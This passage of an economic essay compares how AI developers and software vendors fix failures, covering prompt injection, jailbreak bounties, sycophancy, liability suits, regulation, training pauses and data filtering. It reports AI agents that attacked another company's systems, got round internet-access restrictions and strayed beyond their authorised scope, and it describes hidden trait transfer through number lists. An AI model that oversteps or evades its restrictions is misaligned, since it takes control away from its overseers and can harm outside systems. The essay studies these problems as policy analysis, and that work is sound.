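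In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The loss is modest, but somebody also has to write the security rules. The method is harder to use for open-ended browsing, where the agent must read one page before deciding what to do next. Companies that sell general browser agents have mostly relied on training, filters and asking the user to confirm risky actions. Buyers would notice uncompleted tasks at once but seldom notice a prevented attack, so the lemons argument seems to apply here too.

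### What AI bounties pay for

OpenAI's bug bounty, which opened in April 2023, paid for ordinary security flaws and excluded jailbreaks. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) complain that developers often still limit bounties for AI systems to security. They want these bounties to also cover safety and trustworthiness.

Some developers have since paid for jailbreaks, mostly in narrow areas. In February 2025 Anthropic invited people to get past a new filter meant to block help with chemical weapons, and it paid $55,000 to the four who passed all eight levels. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5, meaning a single prompt that would get it to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

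A universal jailbreak is broader than a single software bug because it defeats the safeguard on many questions at once, so a prize for finding one encourages the developer to strengthen the whole safeguard. But a researcher who worked out how to train a model that resists jailbreaks would earn nothing from these contests, and neither paid for evidence that a model flatters users.

Longpre and Appel summarise a longer, 34-author paper that proposes a shared reporting system like the one for software. An outside researcher would fill in a standard report listing the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one model often turns up in others.

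This system could repeat the software system's habit of dealing with one flaw at a time, but one proposed feature would help with the visible-failures problem. When the flaw is a bad answer, the report should estimate how often that answer appears for relevant prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice for 30 of 1,000 wordings of a question. After a patch, it fails on none of those 1,000 but still fails on 25 of 1,000 new ones. A system that recorded flaws only as open or closed would mark this one closed. The test on new wordings shows that the developer patched the original wordings and not the behaviour, but someone would have to pay for that test.

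### Cheaper repairs by automated researchers

Further training is the most expensive kind of behaviour patch, but AI systems may make it much cheaper. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each failure, five agents read the research, proposed training methods, and tried each method on a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

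The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures where experienced researchers had suggested methods, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the study does not present this as a direct contest. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for the maximum of 48 hours cost about $960. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours on one idea. Neither figure includes the cost of computing or of building the benchmarks.

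A developer that can reduce a known failure this cheaply has less reason to look for its cause. But the improvement carried over to other tests only when the agents optimised for several different benchmarks, so the method works on a kind of failure rather than on one embarrassing conversation. It also reduces a failure without removing it. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

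Repairing one failure can also make another worse. In the study, a slightly weaker model therefore worked on all ten failures of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 together, and any method that significantly worsened one of them was rejected. After about 60 hours, the repaired version scored 65% on the study's safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

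Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no benchmark. Researchers mostly write benchmarks for failures that somebody has already noticed, so the visible-failures argument applies to this method too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even if the AI agents doing the research are not sabotaging it, their work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect, and developers may then wrongly believe that their next model is safe. Mitigation that takes little effort therefore seems likely to favour failures that already have a name and a test.

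### When nobody knows the fix

The main objection to the comparison is that software vendors had alternatives to patching. Programmers knew how to prevent SQL injection for most of the years in which vendors patched it one flaw at a time. Nobody knows how to build a capable chatbot that cannot flatter its users or make things up. The cost of a class-level fix, K, is therefore unknown for chatbots, and even a developer that bore all of its users' losses might patch one flaw at a time, as its rivals do. In that case, we could infer little about incentives from the patching.

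Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in a December 2025 post that prompt injection may be worse than SQL injection. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such boundary, so developers may never remove the flaw completely. The agency advised limiting the damage that a successful attack can do.

The objection is stronger for some failures than others. It is weak for Grok's images, because xAI could have refused the requests, as ChatGPT and Claude immediately did, according to InternetUA. Instead, xAI imposed limits after about two weeks of public outcry, and Reuters' reporters then got past them. The objection is strong for sycophancy. OpenAI could have held back one bad update by listening to its testers, but it had no method that would have ended the problem. Browser agents fall in between, since designs like CaMeL's block much of this class of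 attack but make the agents somewhat less useful.

Critics can reply that incentives also affect which fixes people discover. Mozilla, for example, sponsored Rust when its own browser was full of memory errors. A company that loses little from a failure will probably spend less looking for its cause. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can say how soon an industry with stronger incentives would have found a remedy for flattery.

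It is easier to check whether developers adopt the partial fixes they already have. An agent that only sorts email or books meetings needs much less freedom than a general browser agent, so separating commands from untrusted text should make it only slightly less useful. If developers of such narrow products still rely on training and filters instead, the lack of a complete fix would be a poor excuse.

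## The case that AI developers' incentives differ

AI developers may have stronger reasons than software vendors had to look for fixes that prevent a whole class of failures, even if nobody knows how to build a chatbot that can't flatter its users. For a vendor, such a fix saves money when its cost, K, is less than r(p + sL) added up over ten years, where r is the number of failures a year, p is the cost of repairing each one, L is the users' loss per failure, and s is the vendor's share of that loss. An AI developer can measure r more easily than most vendors could, and L and s may both be far larger. Repairs also sometimes halt work for weeks, which raises p.

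### Failures the developer can count

When customers ran a program on their own machines, the vendor seldom knew how often it failed. AI developers mostly host their models themselves, so they can check samples of real conversations, within the limits of their privacy rules.

This makes it easier to get credit for prevention. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 500 of its 50 million daily conversations. The developer gives half its users a retrained model that fails a tenth as often. After a week, the old model has given dangerous advice 1,750 times and the new one 175 times. The manager can show that the retraining prevented about 1,575 failures, and nobody can object that they might not have happened anyway. The team that built the SQL library in the earlier example had to wait years for comparable evidence.

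However, the method works only for failures the developer has thought of, because someone has to write a program that recognises dangerous advice. Hosting also makes patches cheap and fast, which favours patching, and in Choudhary and Zhang's model it led the vendor to release software with more defects. If AI developers' incentives are better, the main reason must be the size of s and L.

### Lawsuits over deaths

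The best-known claims against AI developers concern deaths, so the economic loss rule, which shielded software vendors, does not apply to them.

Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her allegations that the company lacked proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. The company argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

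Character Technologies, its founders and Google settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the design caused Sewell's death. The defendants did not admit liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*.

OpenAI is fighting the lawsuits against it. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The company blamed his misuse of the product and cited its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice on self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Software vendors had relied on their licences in much the same way, but American courts are generally more reluctant to enforce such terms over a death than over a construction company's faulty bid.

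In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* joined the Raines' case with eleven others. The lawyers who requested this blamed ChatGPT's design, including its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, flattery, constant availability and tendency to prolong conversations. A developer cannot answer such a claim by filtering one bad reply. If the plaintiffs win, damages would therefore give developers a more direct incentive to change a product's design than most software liability does.

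But the cases move slowly. A year after the Raines sued, the judge had only just approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). If a company values each year's money at 0.8 of the previous year's, as in the earlier example, a $100 million judgment five years away is worth about $33 million to it today.

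The courts may also decide that the plaintiffs have no product claim. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

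The number of claims keeps growing. Field (2026) reports in *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* that 30 were filed on a single day in September.

### How much the claims could cost

In March 2026, a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman whose mental health had suffered from her use of Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless scrolling rather than the posts she saw, which is why Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, expects the verdict to matter for chatbots. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta, Instagram's owner, made a profit of about $165 million a day in 2025, according to The Nation. At that rate, Meta would earn the whole award in 52 minutes, and about 10,000 such awards would use up a year's profit.

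Smaller companies have much less room to absorb legal costs. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* mentions only the development costs and puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. The lawsuits clearly hurt, but the company was losing money anyway, so its bankruptcy is poor evidence that they were decisive.

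In the autumn of 2025, before the bankruptcy, the company stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This was a far broader change than a behaviour patch such as a filter, which would have blocked some bad replies, because it removed the feature that the families complained about. By then several families had sued and the press had covered the deaths for a year, so the change fits both the liability explanation and the publicity one.

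Bankruptcy also limits s. If injured users win $200 million from a company that has $40 million left for them, the company bears at most 20% of the loss. Richer backers can make up some of the difference. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal that brought the startup's founders back to Google. Google was also a party to the January settlements.

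### Rules that apply to the model

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but largely identical cases, following Florida's suit in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its product was safe. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to keep users dependent, and Iowa has a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents.

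*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the states' cases rest largely on consumer protection law, so the states did not have to wait for federal AI rules. The cases could also help with the lemons problem, because a developer that risks a penalty for false claims has less reason to exaggerate. But the cheapest way to avoid that penalty is to promise less and leave the model unchanged.

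The European Union regulates the models themselves. Its AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over the model. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, or 12 times the hypothetical $50 million cost of the class-level fix.

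These powers suit class-level fixes better than the software rules do, because the Commission can object to a risk without pointing to a particular flaw. They cover few everyday failures, though, because a failure such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy poses no large-scale risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require an independent audit. New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

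In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, the risk that models used only internally will get around human oversight. That goes further than most software rules, which apply only once a product goes on sale. But OpenAI based the document on its existing Preparedness Framework, which it says already includes practices beyond the legal requirements, so the new laws may have changed what the company publishes more than how it operates.

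### One very large failure

A software vendor could learn from its first flaws because each did limited damage. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, or that escaped its developer's control, might do so much damage that a patch afterwards would be useless. People who expect such failures think developers have a reason to prevent them even if no law requires it.

The cost comparison can include this risk. Suppose a developer bears 1% of ordinary losses and pays $10,000 per patch, and 40 failures a year cost users $5 million each. Suppose also that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would destroy the company, which is worth $100 billion. The expected cost of the disaster to the developer is $100 million a year.

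| What the class-level fix prevents | Developer's ten-year saving | Against a cost of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures only | about $11 million | Patching singly is cheaper |
| Ordinary failures and a tenth of the disaster risk | about $55 million | The fix is cheaper |
| Ordinary failures and all of the disaster risk | about $457 million | The fix is cheaper |

Even a fix that removes only a small part of the risk can therefore be worthwhile. This is probably the strongest reason to expect AI developers to act differently from software vendors.

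The argument depends on a probability that nobody knows, and a manager who thinks the chance of disaster is one in 100,000 will keep patching bugs one at a time. A developer also counts only its own losses, and a company worth $100 billion can lose at most 1% of what a $10 trillion disaster would cost the world. If five equally careless companies are building similar systems, a fix by one of them removes only a fifth of the world's risk, although it makes that company less likely to cause the disaster.

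### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both did more than fix individual failures in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under test attacked another company's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results.

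Anthropic had disclosed security incidents of its own in July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). AP reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards. If OpenAI had only patched the restriction, the run could have continued.

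OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship product planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In April 2025, by contrast, the company had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September, and proposed requiring developers to present a safety case before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such a rule would place the burden of proof on the developer. A developer with a filter for each known failure would still have to explain why unknown failures are unlikely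 to be serious.

A company that spends $10 billion a year on computers for training would waste about $385 million if a pause left them idle for two weeks, though it could use many of them for other work. If every serious incident cost that much, the company could easily justify paying for a class-level fix.

### Reasons for doubt

The pauses all followed incidents that had reached the press or soon would. Microsoft's 2002 halt to Windows development also followed public embarrassment, and it did not eliminate memory errors. A company can use a pause to find a class-level fix, but it can also use the time to improve monitoring and tighten network restrictions, which limits the damage without changing how the model behaves.

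Developers have also dropped promises that became inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It did pause some work that summer, so it still showed some restraint after weakening the promise. But in the cost comparison, one would expect this change from a company that counts a lost lead as part of K.

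On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. CISA's software pledge was too, and it produced little evidence of progress. The new accord is more likely to produce such evidence if the auditors publish what they find, because six large companies are easier to monitor than the pledge's 248 signatories.

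Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the competitive problem in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that the industry coordinate its pace, that outside evaluators work inside the companies, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed a slower pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. There would be less need to coordinate if a company could slow down alone without falling far behind its competitors.

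The launches also continued. On 1 October, days after its second pause, OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT. The pause covered only its most capable models, so the launch may not have broken any promise, but it suggests that the pressure to release agents was as strong as before.

### How to tell new incentives from a reaction to headlines

If incentives have changed, developers should respond to a failure according to how serious it is, whether or not it becomes public. Suppose an independent body lists 20 serious failures over two years, ten of which reached the press. If developers changed their training methods or halted work after eight of the publicised failures but only two of the others, publicity probably drove the response. The press tends to cover the worst failures, so researchers would have to compare failures of similar severity. California's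 incident reports could supply some of the unpublicised cases, if the state let researchers see them.

Internal tests prompted the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests new incentives, but the decision came in the same month as OpenAI's second pause. A similar decision in a quiet year, while a rival was releasing a comparable model, would be much better evidence.

Spending on safety would also help show whether the change lasts. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI did not fulfil a pledge to devote more of its computing to safety research. If developers reported every quarter what share of their computing went to safety research, outsiders could see whether it fell after press coverage faded.

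Court rulings may provide another test. The developer's share of some losses will fall if a judge accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product, and rise if a jury finds for a family like the Raines. Researchers could check whether developers then change how they design memory, flattery and conversations with children, by comparing each developer's practices before and after a ruling and seeing whether developers that nobody had sued made the same changes. Comparing states with different rulings wouldn't work, because developers usually offer the same model throughout the country.

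## Retraining as a chance to fix causes, compared with legacy code

curl's maintainers began writing its C code almost thirty years ago, and they still patch it because replacing it would cost too much. AI developers replace their models every few months. Each time, they could change the training data, the answers that training rewards, or the training method. The hopeful argument is that they should therefore be able to fix the cause of a failure much more cheaply than a software vendor could.

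In the earlier cost comparison, 40 failures a year cost users $5 million each. An AI developer that bore 1% of those losses and paid $10,000 a patch would lose $2.4 million a year. Over ten years, with each year counted at 0.8 of the year before, its losses would total about $11 million, so it would not pay $50 million for a class-level fix. But if $40 million of that were the cost of training a new model, and the developer were going to train one anyway, the fix would add only $10 million and be just worthwhile.

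Developers release models often. The EU requires them to publish a summary of each model's training data, including the date the model was released in Europe. OpenAI gives 11 December 2025 in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), 23 April 2026 in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and 3 September 2026 in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). These releases were each 133 days apart, and OpenAI released other versions in between. Google released new versions of Flash, its faster and cheaper line, even more often. Going by the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, it released four between 19 May and 2 September 2026, the last two 20 days apart.

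### What a new release remakes

A developer can pretrain one model and then release several products that differ mainly in their post-training, so a new version number doesn't always mean a newly pretrained model.

Google based every later model in the Gemini 3 family on Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025 and was not a fine-tune of an earlier model, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Google names seven of these later models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 2026. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025, so anything that Google should have left out of its pretraining data could still affect a product released 16 months after that cutoff.

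OpenAI's case is less clear. Its three models could have come from three pretraining runs in nine months, or all from one pretrained model that it never released. OpenAI declares that each is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", but this was in response to a question in a European Commission (2025) template that covers only modifications of models already on the EU market. OpenAI could have given the same answer in either case.

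The dates suggest that OpenAI did more than that. Its web crawling for GPT-5.2 ended in August 2025, for GPT-5.5 in December and for Astra in May 2026. The Astra data also go back to 2013, while the other two sets begin in about 2018. Developers use web pages mainly for pretraining, so OpenAI probably did at least some new pretraining each time, though it may have continued training an older model on newer text instead of starting again.

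Competition can lead a developer to avoid a large pretraining run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most developers previously used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much more productive ways to post-train models that reason step by step. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

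Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, thinks this is why GPT-5 probably used less computing power in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had. It believes OpenAI had no time for a larger pretraining run, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since November 2023. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster". These are outsiders' estimates, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs. But if Epoch AI is right, the race to release made the deepest kind of fix harder to justify, as it had in software, and OpenAI chose the quicker option.

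So a developer has frequent chances to fix a cause in post-training, such as the reward for users' thumbs-up clicks that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. It has fewer chances to fix a cause in pretraining, and outsiders can't tell exactly how many.

### What the next model inherits

Even a model that a developer pretrains from nothing takes a good deal from its predecessors:

- Data sets. OpenAI's crawled web pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both go back to about 2018, so the two collections cover mostly the same years.
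- Text written by earlier models. OpenAI used GPT-5, its o-series and its GPT-4 family to write training text for GPT-5.2. It used GPT-5.4, among others, for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 for Astra. Google used Gemini 3 models. Anthropic also trained Claude 4 on data it had generated itself, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. In AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin complains that Anthropic's summary doesn't name the models that wrote such text.
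- Reward models, which score answers during post-training. A developer that reuses one also keeps its biases.
- Test suites. These mostly help, since a test for sycophancy can catch flattery in every later model. But a failure that nobody tested for in the last model may get past the same tests in the next one.
- Product commitments. Customers expect the features and the manner they are used to.

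### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

OpenAI has published an unusually clear account of a habit that passed between models. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that it used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. The increase didn't look alarming, but GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often.

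*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

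OpenAI had applied that reward only when training the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins, some of the model's answers became training examples, and training on them produced more mentions. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

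OpenAI dealt with the cause by withdrawing the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removing the reward signal and filtering the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, though it never had a Nerdy personality. For that release, OpenAI had to patch the behaviour by adding an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the goblins.

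This supports the hopeful argument up to a point. Once OpenAI knew the cause, removing it was simple, and the fix could reach later models within months. But goblins are an easy case because you can find them by searching for a word. OpenAI couldn't filter flattery out of its training data that way.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

Filtering can miss a trait even when the developer knows what to look for. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a preference to another through text that never mentioned it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download.

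Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. After that, they asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", using 50 prompts 100 times each. Before training, the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

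The students learned through LoRA, a low-compute kind of further training that keeps the model's own numbers fixed and learns a small correction to them. The rank sets the size of the correction. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, rank 8 means learning 64,000 new numbers instead of changing all 16 million.

| LoRA rank | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
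| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect was strong at middle ranks and weak at low and high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. At rank 32, removing the system prompt that the student had seen in training cut the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. The student didn't pick up a preference for dolphins at all, and the researchers found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way for traits to spread.

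That is reassuring if AI companies train the whole model, as they presumably do for major releases. But Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could test their explanation only on open models.

Cloud and colleagues also found that the effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different pretrained models. If this holds more widely, a new pretraining run would block hidden traits of this kind, while repeated post-training of one pretrained model might not. It would be sensible to check this in the Gemini 3 family, because its members share a base and Google used Gemini 3 models to write some of their training text. The goblins, however, spread through ordinary sentences and needed no hidden channel.

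### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some fixes are possible only at pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to try to stop them from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Their filter has two stages. A program first looks for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small AI model then reads the rest and removes those that seem to contain the dangerous kind of knowledge. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more listed words.

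The filtering took a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 per processor per hour. It used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model. That share should be smaller for a larger model, because the filter processes each document once regardless of model size.

On the stricter of two tests, which used harmless questions from related areas of biology, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on Wikipedia articles, with no harmful intent, undid one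 of those added safeguards but didn't affect the filtered models.

Filtering looks much more like a class-level fix than a behaviour patch does, since an attacker can't uncover knowledge that the model never had. But it leaves a large gap, because if a user pastes in a scientific paper or the model finds one through a search tool, a filtered model can use the information as well as any other. None of the defences survived an attack that combined further training with supplied text. The researchers also added false biology to the training data, expecting it to help, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics.

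Nobody outside the large companies knows how well filtering pretraining data works at their scale. Several had said they did it, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that gave precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Filtering is also better at removing knowledge than habits. A developer can leave out papers on viruses, but people flatter each other in emails, novels and reviews, and a model that had never seen flattery might not recognise it.

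A filter costs much less if the developer decides to use it before the pretraining run. In Epoch AI's illustration a run costs $200 million, so a filter that costs 1% of the run would cost $2 million. A developer that would save $11 million from a class-level fix should pay for that filter. If it discovers the problem after the run, it would have to pay for the run again to use the filter, so it will patch the behaviour and wait for the next run.

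### Patches that do not carry over

A patch to curl stays in the code until somebody removes it, but a behaviour patch made by further training changes only one model. The next model the developer pretrains won't have it. The developer can reuse the training examples, but has to check whether they still work. They can also reuse a system prompt, though the new model may respond to it differently.

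This makes patching more expensive over time. In the same ten-year comparison, with patches at $10,000 each, the class-level fix became cheaper once the developer bore 5.4% of its users' losses. If the developer also had to remake every earlier patch for each new model, that threshold would fall to about 4.8% with one new model a year and about 3.7% with three. These figures exaggerate the effect, because a repeated patch should cost less than the first. They also assume that the class-level fix lasts. A data filter only partly does, because the developer keeps the program but someone has to run it on each new collection of text.

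Replacing a model also gets rid of its bad patches, whereas a workaround from the 1990s can stay in a program for decades because nobody dares to remove it.

### Users who wanted the old model

Frequent replacement works only if users accept the new model. Many rejected GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some missed the old model's manner, but Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes others who had lost a working tool.

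In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Demand may have been higher, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. The campaigners' *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Companies that had built products on GPT-4o could keep using it for the time being.

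Users' attachment to a particular version of ChatGPT is a weaker form of lock-in than the one that protected software vendors. The customers Anderson describes stayed with a vendor because leaving was expensive. ChatGPT's users were attached to a version against OpenAI's wishes, and this delayed the change by six months rather than decades.

OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a warmer personality and more ways to adjust ChatGPT's style. Users had asked for warmth, which is close to the flattery that OpenAI was trying to reduce. The goblins also came from training for adjustable personalities. A developer can discard a model and still rebuild part of its behaviour because customers want it.

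### Whether anyone gains from using the chance

Retraining makes a root fix much easier when the cause lies in post-training and somebody has already found it, as with the goblins. If the cause is in the pretraining data, retraining helps little unless the developer acts before the next pretraining run. Retraining also doesn't make the cause easier to find, which is most of the problem for a failure like flattery.

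Developers also have trouble proving that a root fix worked. A new model usually differs from the old one in its data, rewards and training method, so if it flatters people half as often, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. O'Brien and colleagues could isolate the effect of their filter because they pretrained otherwise similar models with and without it. Repeating that comparison with a $200 million model would cost another $200 million. A cheaper trial on small models gives weaker evidence, so the people who proposed the fix would again struggle to get credit for it.

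Developers also have poor incentives to fix causes at pretraining, because their share of the loss is likely to be smallest where such a fix would do the most good. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can filter questions and answers there, so it gains less from leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. Leaving that knowledge out matters most when the developer releases the model for anyone to download, because users can then remove other safeguards. But once people have copies, the developer can't recall them and bears little of the resulting harm.

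OpenAI had its own reasons to track down the goblins, since its employees and customers kept encountering them. A failure that users don't notice creates no such pressure, and neither do the EU's summaries, which cover what data a developer used but not which known failures it tried to remove by changing the data. The European Commission can already demand documents from the developers of the most powerful models. It could ask them about those failures before each new pretraining run, when the answer would still be easy to act on.
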